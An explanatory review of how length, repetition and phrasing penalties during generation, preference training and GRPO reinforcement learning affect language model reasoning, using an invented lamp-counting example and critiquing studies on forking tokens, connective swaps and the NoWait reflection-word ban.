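# When penalties on length, repetition and phrasing help or harm the reasoning of language models

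## What is a surface penalty, and where does it act?

A surface penalty makes a language model less likely to write text with a particular surface feature, which is a property that a simple program can detect without judging whether the text is right. Common examples are length, repeated words and particular phrases. Developers apply these penalties during training or while the model generates text, usually because long responses cost money, repetition can continue without end, and stock phrases are dull to read. But a model that works through a problem in writing has to restate numbers, link one result to the next and sometimes correct a mistake, which makes the text longer and repeats words and familiar phrases. A penalty meant to remove waste can therefore also remove steps the model needs.

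### Reasoning as text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Each token's probability is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of its logit, divided by the sum of these values over all tokens. Sampling means drawing the next token at random with those probabilities. The model then adds the drawn token to the text and computes new logits from the longer text, so every token it writes is an input to the steps that follow.

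A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer, helps because each step can use the intermediate results already written down. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on school arithmetic problems with written-out solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the test problems. When they trained the model to give the answer with no steps, it solved 5.2%. The model is old by now, and the comparison removes every step at once, so we can't tell from it which steps mattered.

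An invented problem illustrates the difficulty. A shop receives 4 crates of 12 lamps. Six lamps arrive broken, and the shop sells the rest in pairs. How many pairs can it sell? In the solution below, bold marks words that express a value or relation used in later steps, and italics mark filler.

1. *Okay, so let me think about this problem.*
2. 4 crates of 12 lamps make **48** lamps.
3. The **48** lamps sell in pairs, **so** that is 24 pairs.
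4. **Wait**, 6 of the **48** lamps are broken, **so** that leaves **42** good ones.
5. The **42** good lamps **therefore** make **21** pairs.
6. *Wait, let me check that: 42 divided by 2 is 21, so 21 pairs.*

"So" and "therefore" are logical connectives, words that state how one step relates to the next. "Wait" is a reflection word, like "hmm" or "alternatively", and often opens a check or a change of approach. A connective step is a passage that joins one result to the next by stating a relation, restating a value, checking a result or changing course. Line 4 is a connective step that does nearly all of these.

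Now compare lines 4 and 6. Each has fourteen words, opens with "Wait" and contains one "so". If the model leaves out line 4, the solution ends at 24, which is wrong. If it leaves out line 6, nothing changes. A rule that counts words gives both lines the same penalty, and so does a rule that counts "wait". A rule against repeated words does no better, because the third "48" is a repeat in just the way that the second "let me" is. (A better solution would never have contained line 3, and then it would not need the "Wait" either. But this one did contain line 3.)

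Line 6 is filler only because line 5 is right. If line 5 had given 22 pairs, line 6 would have corrected the answer. Telling useful checks from useless ones requires doing some of the arithmetic, which a surface penalty by definition does not do.

### Why developers penalise length, repetition and phrasing

Length is the feature with the most obvious drawback, since every token takes computing power and time. Reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping is usually called *overthinking*, and *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes it as adding delay and cost without improving accuracy. DeepSeek-AI, the company that made the R1 reasoning model, acknowledged in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the model still reasoned excessively on simple questions. Much of the excess is rechecking. In their survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in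 Large Reasoning Models*, Zhu and Li (2025) cite Chen and colleagues, who observed that the first solution in a response is correct in most cases and that later solutions add little.

Repetition can cause a worse failure. A model's own text is part of the input for its next token, so each time a sentence is repeated, it can become more likely to appear again. The model can get stuck in a loop until it reaches a length limit, without ever giving an answer. Lowering the probability of tokens the model has already used is a natural way to break the loop.

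Penalties on phrasing mostly come from complaints about style. Models overuse certain stock expressions, readers get tired of them, and a developer who wants fresher prose may penalize those specific expressions. In a chain of thought, developers usually penalize reflection words instead, because these words so often begin a check like the one in line 6.

### Changing the logits during generation

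The most direct place to apply a penalty is the moment of writing. The model computes its logits as usual, and the program that runs it lowers some of them before sampling:

new logit = old logit − penalty

Suppose the lamp solution has just reached the end of line 3, with its wrong figure of 24 pairs, and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next: "Wait" with a logit of 2, "So" with 1 and "The" with 0. The formula gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Subtracting a penalty of 3 from the logit of "Wait" lowers it to −1. The probability of "Wait" then drops to 9%, while that of "So" rises to 67%, and a line that starts with "So" will quite likely give 24 as the answer. A very large penalty effectively bans a token by reducing its probability to almost zero.

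This penalty changes nothing inside the model, and a developer can switch it off at once. Zhu and Li describe two research groups that lower the logits of "wait"-like tokens in this way to get shorter reasoning. The penalty is the same size each time, although Zhu and Li note that some of these tokens lead to a correction or a new idea while others merely affirm what came before.

### Choosing which text to prefer in fine-tuning

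The other two places are in training, where a penalty has a lasting effect because it changes the model's parameters. The simplest kind of training on finished text is imitation training, which most papers call supervised fine-tuning. The developer adjusts the parameters to make each next token of the text more probable. When another model wrote the text, the result is a distilled model. For example, DeepSeek-AI distilled several small reasoning models from R1. Because imitation works token by token, a distilled model learns the larger model's phrasing as well as its methods.

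Preference training uses two responses to the same prompt, one that the developer prefers and one that they reject. It adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used method of this kind. Developers can apply a surface penalty through their choice of pairs, without a separate formula. If the preferred response is always the shorter one, the model learns to write less.

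Zhu and Li report that Su and colleagues sampled two responses and always preferred the shorter, whether or not its answer was correct. This method doesn't require anyone to check answers, but in the lamps example it would prefer a response that stops after line 3 to the full solution. According to the same survey, Chen and colleagues cut the redundant reasoning after the first correct solution but kept a second correct solution so that the model would still reflect on its work.

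### Changing the reward in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. It writes several complete responses, called rollouts, to the same problem. In mathematics, a program usually checks each rollout's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes rollouts with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely.

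*DeepSeek-R1* is the best-known example. DeepSeek-AI trained a model called R1-Zero with a reward for correct final answers and for a fixed format that separated the reasoning from the answer. The reward put no other constraint on the reasoning. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. DeepSeek-AI took this as the model developing reflection by itself, and argued that imitating human solutions could hold a model back because people often don't write down their checks. That is plausible, but the fact that accuracy and the use of "wait" both rose does not prove that the reflection improved accuracy.

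How does a set of rewards become a direction for training? *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method that DeepSeek-AI later used for R1, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares each rollout with the others for the same problem. Subtract the group's average reward from the rollout's own reward, divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and the result is the rollout's advantage. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and every token in the rollout gets the same value. The variant in *VERPO* (2026) skips the division, which makes for easier arithmetic:

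advantage = reward − average reward of the group

A surface penalty enters through the reward:

reward = correctness − weight × feature

The feature can be a count of tokens, repeated phrases or uses of the word "wait". This example uses length, with a weight of 0.01 per token, and four invented rollouts for the lamp problem.

| Rollout | Answer | Tokens | Advantage without penalty | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
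|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | wrong | 30 | −0.75 | −0.30 | −0.45 |
| B | correct | 50 | +0.25 | 0.50 | +0.35 |
| C | correct | 70 | +0.25 | 0.30 | +0.15 |
| D | correct | 90 | +0.25 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

Rollout D has the right answer, but training now makes it less likely. If D contains the correction about the broken lamps, that correction becomes less likely along with any padding around it. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) objects that penalties on total length penalize every token equally, whether it belongs to sound reasoning or to needless elaboration. The penalty also weakens the push against rollout A, which is short and wrong. With a smaller penalty weight, D's advantage in this group would stay positive.

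The weight of a length penalty can matter little when every rollout in a group is correct. Without a penalty, the rewards are identical, so every rollout has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With a penalty, the rewards differ only because of length. If the method divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, as the original version does, the weight cancels out, because the division scales even tiny differences up to full size. This may be what a developer wants on problems that the model always gets right. However, *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) warns that simply mixing a length penalty into the correctness reward often lowers overall performance.

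### The tests that researchers use

Most experiments on surface penalties measure accuracy on a few sets of mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers. Cobbe and colleagues' GSM8K has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. MATH-500 has 500 competition-style problems selected from a set of 12,500, and *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as covering seven subjects at five levels of difficulty. The AMC problems come from the American Mathematics Competitions, the school contests through which students qualify for the AIME.

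The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour test for students, run by the Mathematical Association of America. It has 15 questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. There are two versions a year, and AI researchers usually pool them into one test of 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), a published version of the AIME for testing AI models, lists GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, at 76.7%, or 23 problems out of 30, with a standard error of 7.9 points. In a single run, a difference of one or two problems, or about three to seven points, could easily be luck.

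The easier tests have the opposite defect. *MathArena* (2025) described GSM8K and MATH as largely saturated, meaning that recent models solved nearly all the problems, and found evidence that the AIME 2024 problems had leaked into training data. Many experiments on shorter reasoning partly avoid these problems by using small models. Zhu and Li found that the most common choices were models distilled from R1 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, and QwQ, an open reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. Even so, a model that can solve a problem without checking its work will still solve it after a penalty has removed the checks, so a steady score on GSM8K is weak evidence that the penalty did no damage.

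## Which words and steps does a correct answer depend on?

To test whether an answer depends on a passage in a chain of thought, researchers can remove the passage, let the model write the rest again and check whether the answer changes. But a chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens, and because sampling is random, each passage needs more than one rewrite. Many researchers therefore start by measuring how uncertain the model was at each token, which takes less computation.

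### Forking tokens

Token entropy is the usual measure of this uncertainty. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, then

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + …)

Entropy is 0 when a single token has all the probability, and 0.69 when two tokens have an even chance. It is 0.83 at the end of line 3 of the lamp solution, where "Wait", "So" and "The" had probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. It is close to 0.01 in the middle of a long word, where the model gives the ending a probability of 99.9%. The same word, such as "so", can have high entropy in one line, where it is one of several options, and low entropy in another, where it is the only natural continuation.

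Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, generated while working on AIME problems. Over half of the tokens had entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had entropy above 0.672, roughly the uncertainty of a coin toss. Among tokens that appeared more than 100 times, those with the highest average entropy included connectives such as "however", "thus", "because" and "unless", the reflection word "wait", and words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". Word endings, bits of code and parts of formulas had the lowest averages. Wang and colleagues called the high-entropy tokens *forking tokens*, because several lines of reasoning can continue from that point.

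Wang and colleagues tested whether the choice at a fork matters by varying the temperature, a number that divides every logit before the model turns logits into probabilities. A low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, and a high one brings the probabilities closer together. In the lamp example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "Wait" from 67% to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 51%. They used one temperature at the forks, defined as positions with entropy above 0.672, and another everywhere else. Lowering the temperature at the forks reduced AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it moderately at the forks improved the scores, while raising it elsewhere could make the model write nonsense.

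Some of this follows from simple arithmetic. Where one token already has 99.9% of the probability, lowering the temperature changes almost nothing, and raising it mainly makes misspellings and wrong digits more likely. The drop in accuracy when the model chose the most likely option more often at the forks is more informative. It suggests that the model does better if it sometimes writes a less likely word there, though the test does not show which words or forks are responsible.

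### Training on the forks alone

The second test used reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues used a variant of GRPO but kept the updates only for the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch, instead of for every token.

The larger Qwen models improved more when trained only on the forks, which make up 20% of tokens, than when trained on all tokens. With 32 billion parameters, the model trained on forks scored 63.5% rather than 55.8% on AIME 2024 and 56.7% rather than 45.6% on AIME 2025, averaged over 16 responses per problem. Across six mathematics tests, the average gain was 4.1 points for this model, 3.0 for the one with 14 billion parameters and 0.5 for the one with 8 billion. The smallest model did clearly worse when trained on the other 80% of tokens than when trained on all of them. Wang and colleagues also tried Llama-3.1-8B, which again scored higher when trained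 on the forks, but they considered this result less convincing because both versions scored poorly.

The responses also became longer, by 24% on average for the largest model and 61% for the middle one. A length penalty would discourage this growth, even though some of it came with better answers.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, got a compatible result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They trained it separately on tokens with above-average and below-average entropy, and separately on correct and wrong rollouts. Training on low-entropy tokens helped at first, then stalled. With correct rollouts, it took 5.5 times as many steps as training on high-entropy tokens to reach the same average accuracy on AIME 2024.

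An answer depends on more than the forks. Line 3 of the lamp solution restates the value 48 from line 2. A competent model would write 48 there with near certainty, so training has nothing to improve at that point. But if something forced the model to write 47, the later steps would go wrong. These experiments show where a model still has something to learn, but not everything its answer depends on.

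### Replacing a single connective

Changing a word and seeing whether the answer changes gives more direct evidence. Park and Lei (2026) did this with connectives in *Where Reasoning Breaks*. They listed connectives in ten classes, including causal ("therefore", "because"), contrast ("but", "whereas"), condition ("if", "unless") and instantiation ("for example"). They left out "and" and "or", which mostly serve a grammatical function. The listed words and phrases made up 4.05% of the tokens written by Gemma-3-4b-it and 6.73% of those by Phi-4-mini-instruct, two small open models.

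The main experiment used ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles in which the model must use clues to work out who has what. The model first solved each puzzle by taking the most likely token at each step. Park and Lei then replaced one connective with a random one from their list, let the model continue from there, and compared the two answers.

| | Correct after the change | Wrong after the change | Total |
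|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 23.4% | 16.3% | 39.7% |
| Wrong before | 9.8% | 50.5% | 60.3% |

The change broke 41.1% of the chains that were correct before (16.3 of 39.7 percentage points). Park and Lei report that it repaired 16.2% of those that were wrong before (9.8 of 60.3 points). Because the repairs partly offset the breaks, overall accuracy fell only from 39.7% to 33.2%.

Park and Lei concluded from the gap between 41% and 16% that far more connectives derail a chain than correct it, but the gap could also come from random retries. Suppose the change had no particular meaning and simply made the model attempt the rest of the puzzle afresh in 57% of cases, with a 28% chance of success each time. It would then break 41% of the correct chains and repair 16% of the wrong ones. On puzzles that a model usually fails, almost any disturbance will break a larger share of the correct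 chains than it repairs of the wrong ones.

Park and Lei compared connectives with other words on the deductive problems in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Replacing a connective with a random connective broke 22.8% of correct chains, while replacing some other high-entropy (uncertain) token with a random token broke 13.0%. Correct chains were therefore more sensitive to changes in connectives than in other uncertain words, although changing those other words still did more than half as much damage.

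When Park and Lei replaced a connective with another from the same class, such as "but" with "however", they still broke 21.7% of correct chains. This is only 1.1 points less than with a random connective, and they give no error bars. Any change at that point seems to disrupt the model's reasoning, and whether the new word keeps the logical relation seems to matter little.

But the classes are loose, so a swap within one can reverse the relation or garble the sentence. The causal class, for example, contains "because", which introduces a cause, and "therefore", which introduces a consequence. It also contains "due to", which rarely fits grammatically in place of either. The comparison with other tokens is also flawed, because a random token in the middle of a sentence is an obvious error that a model may ignore, while a wrong "however" reads naturally and can mislead it. A cleaner test would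 replace connectives with true synonyms and other words with plausible alternatives.

Park and Lei have some evidence that the relation matters. In Gemma-3-4b-it's wrong chains on BIG-Bench Hard, 61.0% of the repairs made by changing a connective's class replaced a causal connective. Changing a causal connective to one like "for example" repaired 38.6% of the chains in which they tried it. They think the model had drawn a conclusion too early and the new word stopped it. This is plausible, and it means that a "therefore" can also do harm. But the model solves 75.3% of these problems anyway, so a fresh attempt would often succeed whatever word it began with.

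If the choice of connective matters this much, choosing it better should help. Park and Lei tried several ways. In one, when the model was about to write a connective and other connectives were among its 20 most likely tokens, a program extended each option by 20 tokens and kept the connective with the most confident continuation. This raised Gemma-3-4b-it's score on ZebraLogic from 38.8% to 42.0%, but the 12-billion-parameter version's score fell from 53.2% to 52.4%. Both changes are small compared with the 41.1%, though a better way of choosing might do more, since a confident continuation isn't always a correct one.

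None of this evidence measures the effect of a surface penalty directly. A penalty on "therefore" makes the model use its own next choice rather than a random connective, and that choice may be "so" or "thus" and work equally well. For most of the uncertain connectives, Park and Lei found at least one other connective among the model's five most likely tokens. However, they changed only one word per chain, while a penalty acts on every occurrence. Experiments that ban reflection words throughout a response test that situation better.

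### Uncertain words that change nothing

Entropy is an imperfect guide for a developer who wants to protect important words, such as connectives, from a penalty, because most uncertain words are not connectives. Park and Lei found that among the tenth of tokens with the highest entropy, connectives made up about 18% in both models, which is several times their share of the whole text.

This is compatible with the word list in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, which ranks words by how uncertain the model is when it writes them and gives little information about how many of the uncertain positions they fill. Later support for the connection has a similar limit. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports that high-entropy tokens are mainly transition words, but its analysis of frequent tokens kept only complete English words, excluding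 numbers, symbols and fragments.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, compared the entropy of tokens with their function. They separated *planning tokens*, which set the direction of a solution, from tokens that carry it out. Typical planning phrases are "we can use the fact that" and "let's try a different approach". To find them, they took phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. Most planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy. But fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens belonged to a planning phrase, and many of the others were only variations in phrasing or calculation.

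The exact share depends on their list of common phrases, which misses plans in unusual words and can't separate a useful "let me check" from an idle one. Still, when Wang, Xu and colleagues used the list to increase the advantage of planning tokens in GRPO, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 65.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 60.0% under ordinary GRPO. Results for a Llama model were mixed.

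*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) shows that the choice of word at a high-entropy position does not always affect the answer. A model may give "company" and "company's" similar probabilities, which makes the entropy high, although both lead to the same answer. The paper's method therefore uses entropy only to pick candidate positions. At each one, it substitutes the most likely alternatives, has the model write several continuations, and counts how many reach a different final answer. The position counts as a fork only if enough continuations do.

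They applied this to the financial task of deciding whether two figures in a company's documents refer to the same fact. In their worked example, the forks were content words, such as "2024" or "2023" and "different" or "consistent". Most forks were task words like these in a model trained first on human-written reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, while many were connectives, such as "but", "if" and "because", in a model trained with reinforcement learning alone. So connectives can pass this stricter test, at least in some models. The first model was slightly more accurate (90.3% against 88.1%), but the task follows a fixed procedure, so the pattern may not hold for mathematics, where each problem needs its own approach.

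On average, a token can't reveal more about whether the final answer will be correct than the token's entropy, as He and colleagues prove. If the model was almost certain to write a token, seeing it tells you almost nothing new. If the model was undecided, the choice may reveal a lot about the outcome, or nothing, as with "company" and "company's". High entropy therefore shows only where a choice could matter.

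A low-entropy token can still be unsafe to penalise. The proof concerns choices the model makes by itself, but a penalty can force it to change a token it would otherwise have written every time, like the repeated 48.

Attempts to cut text by entropy have produced contradictory results. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a study, on 50 test problems, in which removing up to 80% of low-entropy steps did not change accuracy, while removing high-entropy steps reduced it sharply. It also cites work in which discarding high-entropy tokens improved accuracy. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) offers the explanation that a single entropy value mixes uncertainty about format, about where the reasoning goes next and about content. It cites an experiment in which entropy was no better than random selection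 once the researchers controlled for formatting and numbers.

### Checks that confirm what the model already has

Whole steps are easier to judge than single words. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much individual sentences influenced the reasoning that followed, and found that a few had far more influence than the rest. These typically made a plan or, like line 4 of the lamp solution, went back on an earlier step.

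Unlike line 4, most rechecking doesn't change the answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked every line that contained a possible final answer, and human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of its marks. The paper defined a *reflection* as the text between one such answer and the next. Over 90% of reflections ended with the same answer they started from, right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

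This is partly because the models reflected more on easy problems, where the first answer is usually right and needs no correction. The definition of reflection also excludes every check before the first answer, so a "wait" that fixes a number halfway through the working doesn't count. The finding supports cutting what comes after an answer much more than penalizing "wait" wherever it occurs.

Kang and colleagues also tested how much worse the model does if it stops early. They used a small detector to identify Qwen3-8B's first answer and end the reasoning there. In a second version, another small model first predicted from the question whether reflection would help, and if so, the reasoning continued to the third answer.

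| Test | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, first answer only | Tokens saved | Accuracy, adapted to the question | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 28.7% | 79.6% | 21.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 23.2% | 65.8% | 21.7% |
| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 36.5% | 89.4% | 34.1% |
| MATH-500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 49.4% | 96.0% | 37.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2% | 76.9% | 28.4% | 78.4% | 19.1% |
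| Average | 84.7% | 80.9% | 29.9% | 81.8% | 24.5% |

On MATH-500, halving the tokens lowered accuracy by three points and more than doubled the share of wrong answers, from 2.6% to 5.6%. Whether the saving justifies the extra errors depends on the use. Reflections that correct an error can be rare and still matter, because one response may contain several reflections and needs only one of them to work. Some of the loss may also come from the detector stopping in the wrong place.

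Reflections were also useful as training data. Kang and colleagues took correct solutions with many reflections and cut them at the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They fine-tuned two small models on each version, always with 28 million tokens of training text. The models trained on solutions cut at the sixth answer scored 4.05 points higher on average than those trained on solutions cut at the first, despite seeing only about half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and later corrections accounted for the other 0.3.

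Kang and colleagues suggest that a solution with several reflections may show the model several ways to solve the same problem. Such solutions don't seem to teach the model to correct its mistakes. When they varied the share of training problems whose solutions included a successful correction from 0% to 100%, accuracy changed by no more than 1.7 points, and the models became no better at fixing wrong answers. A developer who cuts off training solutions after the first answer may therefore remove text that the solutions didn't need but that the model would have learned from.

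Counting words in finished responses can't replace experiments like these. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found more words like "however" and "alternatively" in the wrong responses of reasoning models than in their correct ones. Such words may cause mistakes, or hard problems may cause both more changes of approach and more mistakes. In the second case, suppressing the words would take away attempts to recover.

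### What makes a step necessary

A step is necessary to the extent that the model would fail without it:

necessity = chance of a correct answer with the step − chance without it

For the second chance, the model continues on its own from where the step would have been. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) draws a similar distinction for single tokens. It uses entropy to choose candidates, then separately scores how much the reasoning depends on each one, because some uncertain tokens, such as connectives, may carry little content. Some training methods estimate the importance of steps to decide what to penalise.

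Line 4 of the lamp solution corrects the omission of the broken lamps. Suppose the model always answers correctly with this line, but accounts for the broken lamps only one time in five without it. The line's necessity is then 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Line 6 has a necessity of 0, but the same words would have had a high necessity if line 5 had been wrong. A more capable model might correct the omission without writing the correction down, and so need neither line. Necessity therefore depends on the errors already in the text and on what the model can do without writing it down, so it can't be determined from the wording alone.

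Entropy doesn't measure these things either. Either "Wait" line could begin at a position with an entropy of 0.83. In the earlier example, the penalty of 3 on "Wait" only swapped the probabilities among the three tokens, so the entropy stayed at 0.83 even though the likely answer changed from 21 pairs to 24.

If a solution contains an error and two later checks that would each catch it, removing either check alone does no harm, so each has a necessity of 0. A penalty on checking would tend to remove both, leaving the error uncorrected.

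## What happens when reflection words are banned during generation?

Banning reflection words is the most direct way to test whether a model needs them. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, used NoWait, a method that blocks a list of words throughout the response and needs no training. Three large models then wrote 13% to 31% fewer tokens on mathematics problems, with accuracy changes ranging from a 2-point loss to a 6-point gain. Smaller models lost far more accuracy on the hardest problems.

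### How NoWait chooses and blocks words

To find words to ban, Wang, Feng and colleagues ran QwQ-32B 32 times on the AIME 2025 problems, split the responses at blank lines and took the most frequent words. They report 15 words, but their list has 17. Only six of these express hesitation or a change of approach: "wait", "hmm", "oh", "ah", "maybe" and "alternatively". "But" and "however" are logical connectives, while "check", "double-check" and "verify" refer to checking. The other six, "any", "other", "another", "alternative", "again" and "now", are ordinary words that can appear anywhere in a mathematical argument.

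A model's vocabulary has separate tokens for "wait", "Wait" and "WAIT", with and without a space in front, so NoWait searches the whole vocabulary for tokens that contain a listed word. This also catches unrelated words such as "Ohio" (which contains "oh"), which the researchers removed by hand. The same rule would catch "known" ("now"), "many" ("any") and "distribution" ("but"), so the effect of the ban depends partly on how carefully someone cleaned the list.

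At every generation step, a program sets the logits of all the tokens remaining on the list to a large negative number. In the lamp example, the probability of "Wait" after line 3 drops from 67% to practically zero, and "So" and "The" rise to 73% and 27%. The model can no longer begin line 4 with "Wait", "But" or "However". It can still write "Actually, 6 of the 48 lamps are broken", because "actually" is not on the list.

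### Scores with and without the ban

The table gives accuracy before and after the ban, in per cent. Wang, Feng and colleagues report five runs per test.

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tokens saved, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 14% |
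| Qwen3-14B | 96.3 → 95.5 | 78.7 → 73.3 | 78.0 → 61.3 | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.5 → 94.5 | 77.3 → 72.7 | 74.6 → 60.0 | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.8 → 95.5 | 70.0 → 65.3 | 70.0 → 56.7 | 32% |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 71.5 → 72.0 | 39.3 → 30.7 | 44.7 → 33.3 | 38% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.0 → 72.0 | 34.7 → 26.7 | 40.0 → 31.3 | 40% |

AMC is the easiest of the three problem sets, and no model lost more than 3 points on it. On AIME 2025, the three smaller Qwen3 models lost 13 to 17 points.

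The models that performed well under the ban still depended on their reasoning. When Wang, Feng and colleagues used a prompt to make QwQ-32B skip most of its reasoning, its score on AIME 2025 fell from 66.7% to 40.0%. QwQ keeps most of the benefit of its long chain of thought when the 17 words are banned.

Results were worse on questions about images. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking is a small model that reads both text and images. Its score on EMMA-mini, which requires reasoning over both, fell by about a fifth, from 34.75% to 27.50%, while it used 60% fewer tokens. Wang, Feng and colleagues call the average loss for this model modest, but each of the two models they tested on images scored lower on all four of its tests.

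### Noise and the token limit

QwQ-32B's gain on AIME 2025 amounts to 102 correct answers instead of 100, out of 150 attempts (five runs of 30 problems). If the attempts were independent, the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 5 points. The real error is somewhat smaller, because both scores come from the same problems, but neither QwQ's gain of 1.3 points nor Qwen3-32B's loss of 2.2 is strong evidence of an effect. (Qwen3-32B's 64.4% isn't a possible score for 150 attempts. It fits 58 correct answers out of 90, which suggests three runs.) The losses of 13 to 17 points are too large to dismiss as sampling error.

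The token limit is a more awkward problem. Wang, Feng and colleagues stopped each response at 32,768 tokens and counted it as wrong if the model was still reasoning. A ban that shortens responses lets more of them finish, which can raise the score even if the reasoning is no better. If the ban let three more of QwQ's 150 attempts finish and two of those were correct, that would explain the whole gain. The gains of 4 and 6 points on the AMC might have a similar cause. A user with the same limit still benefits, but one who can let the model run longer may not. Counting the unfinished responses with and without the ban would separate this effect from any improvement in reasoning.

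Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, banned a different list of 35 entries, including "wait", "hmm", "I", "let" and "assume", and set a much tighter limit of 4,096 tokens. Under their ban, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose from 21.6% to 23.4% on AIME 2024, whereas under NoWait the same model fell from 34.7% to 26.7% on the same problems. Without the ban, its responses in the NoWait experiment averaged 7,755 tokens, nearly twice Yu and colleagues' limit, so many of their unbanned responses must have been cut off. The 1.8-point gain is therefore not good evidence that the ban improved reasoning. The limit may not be the only reason for the reversal, since the word lists and prompts also differ.

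### Do distilled models depend on the words more?

Wang, Feng and colleagues attribute the smaller models' losses to their training. They class Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus as trained with reinforcement learning, and the smaller Qwen3 models as distilled. They think reinforcement learning makes a model reflect too readily, so a ban mostly removes unnecessary checks. A distilled model, they argue, has copied the structure of another model's reasoning, and banning the words that hold this structure together stops it from checking properly.

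This may be right, but the Qwen3 comparison can't establish it, because the models differ in both training and size. The distilled models have 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and the other model has 32 billion. A smaller model may simply be worse at finding another way to express a check. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also has 14 billion parameters and held up well, which suggests that size isn't the whole explanation, but it comes from a different family with different training data.

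The starting scores on AIME 2025 are also odd. Without the ban, Qwen3-14B scored 78.0%, Qwen3-8B 74.6% and Qwen3-4B 70.0%, all higher than Qwen3-32B at 66.7%. With the ban, the four models rank by size, as expected. If the 32B model's starting score was low by chance, the experiment understates its loss. Had it started at 78%, like the 14B model, it would have lost nearly 14 points, and the contrast with the smaller models would have disappeared. The size of the effect on AIME 2024 is more believable because the starting scores there are in the expected order. On that test, the smaller models lost about 5 points each and the largest gained 2.

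On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the contrast disappears. Qwen3-32B lost 6.1 points, more than Qwen3-14B (4.8) or Qwen3-8B (5.4). Qwen3-4B reportedly rose from 53.5% to 76.3%, which is probably an error because it would put the smallest model far ahead of the largest.

A fairer test would compare a distilled model with a reinforcement-trained model of the same size. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. They blocked only "wait", and only where the model gave it a probability below a chosen threshold. With the threshold at 90%, R1-Distill-32B and QwQ-32B each lost an average of 1.0 point across four mathematics tests. On AIME 2024 alone, the distilled model lost 4.1 points and QwQ lost 1.6, a difference in the direction Wang, Feng and colleagues would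 predict. But the test used eight responses to each of 30 problems, so a gap of 2.5 points could easily be chance.

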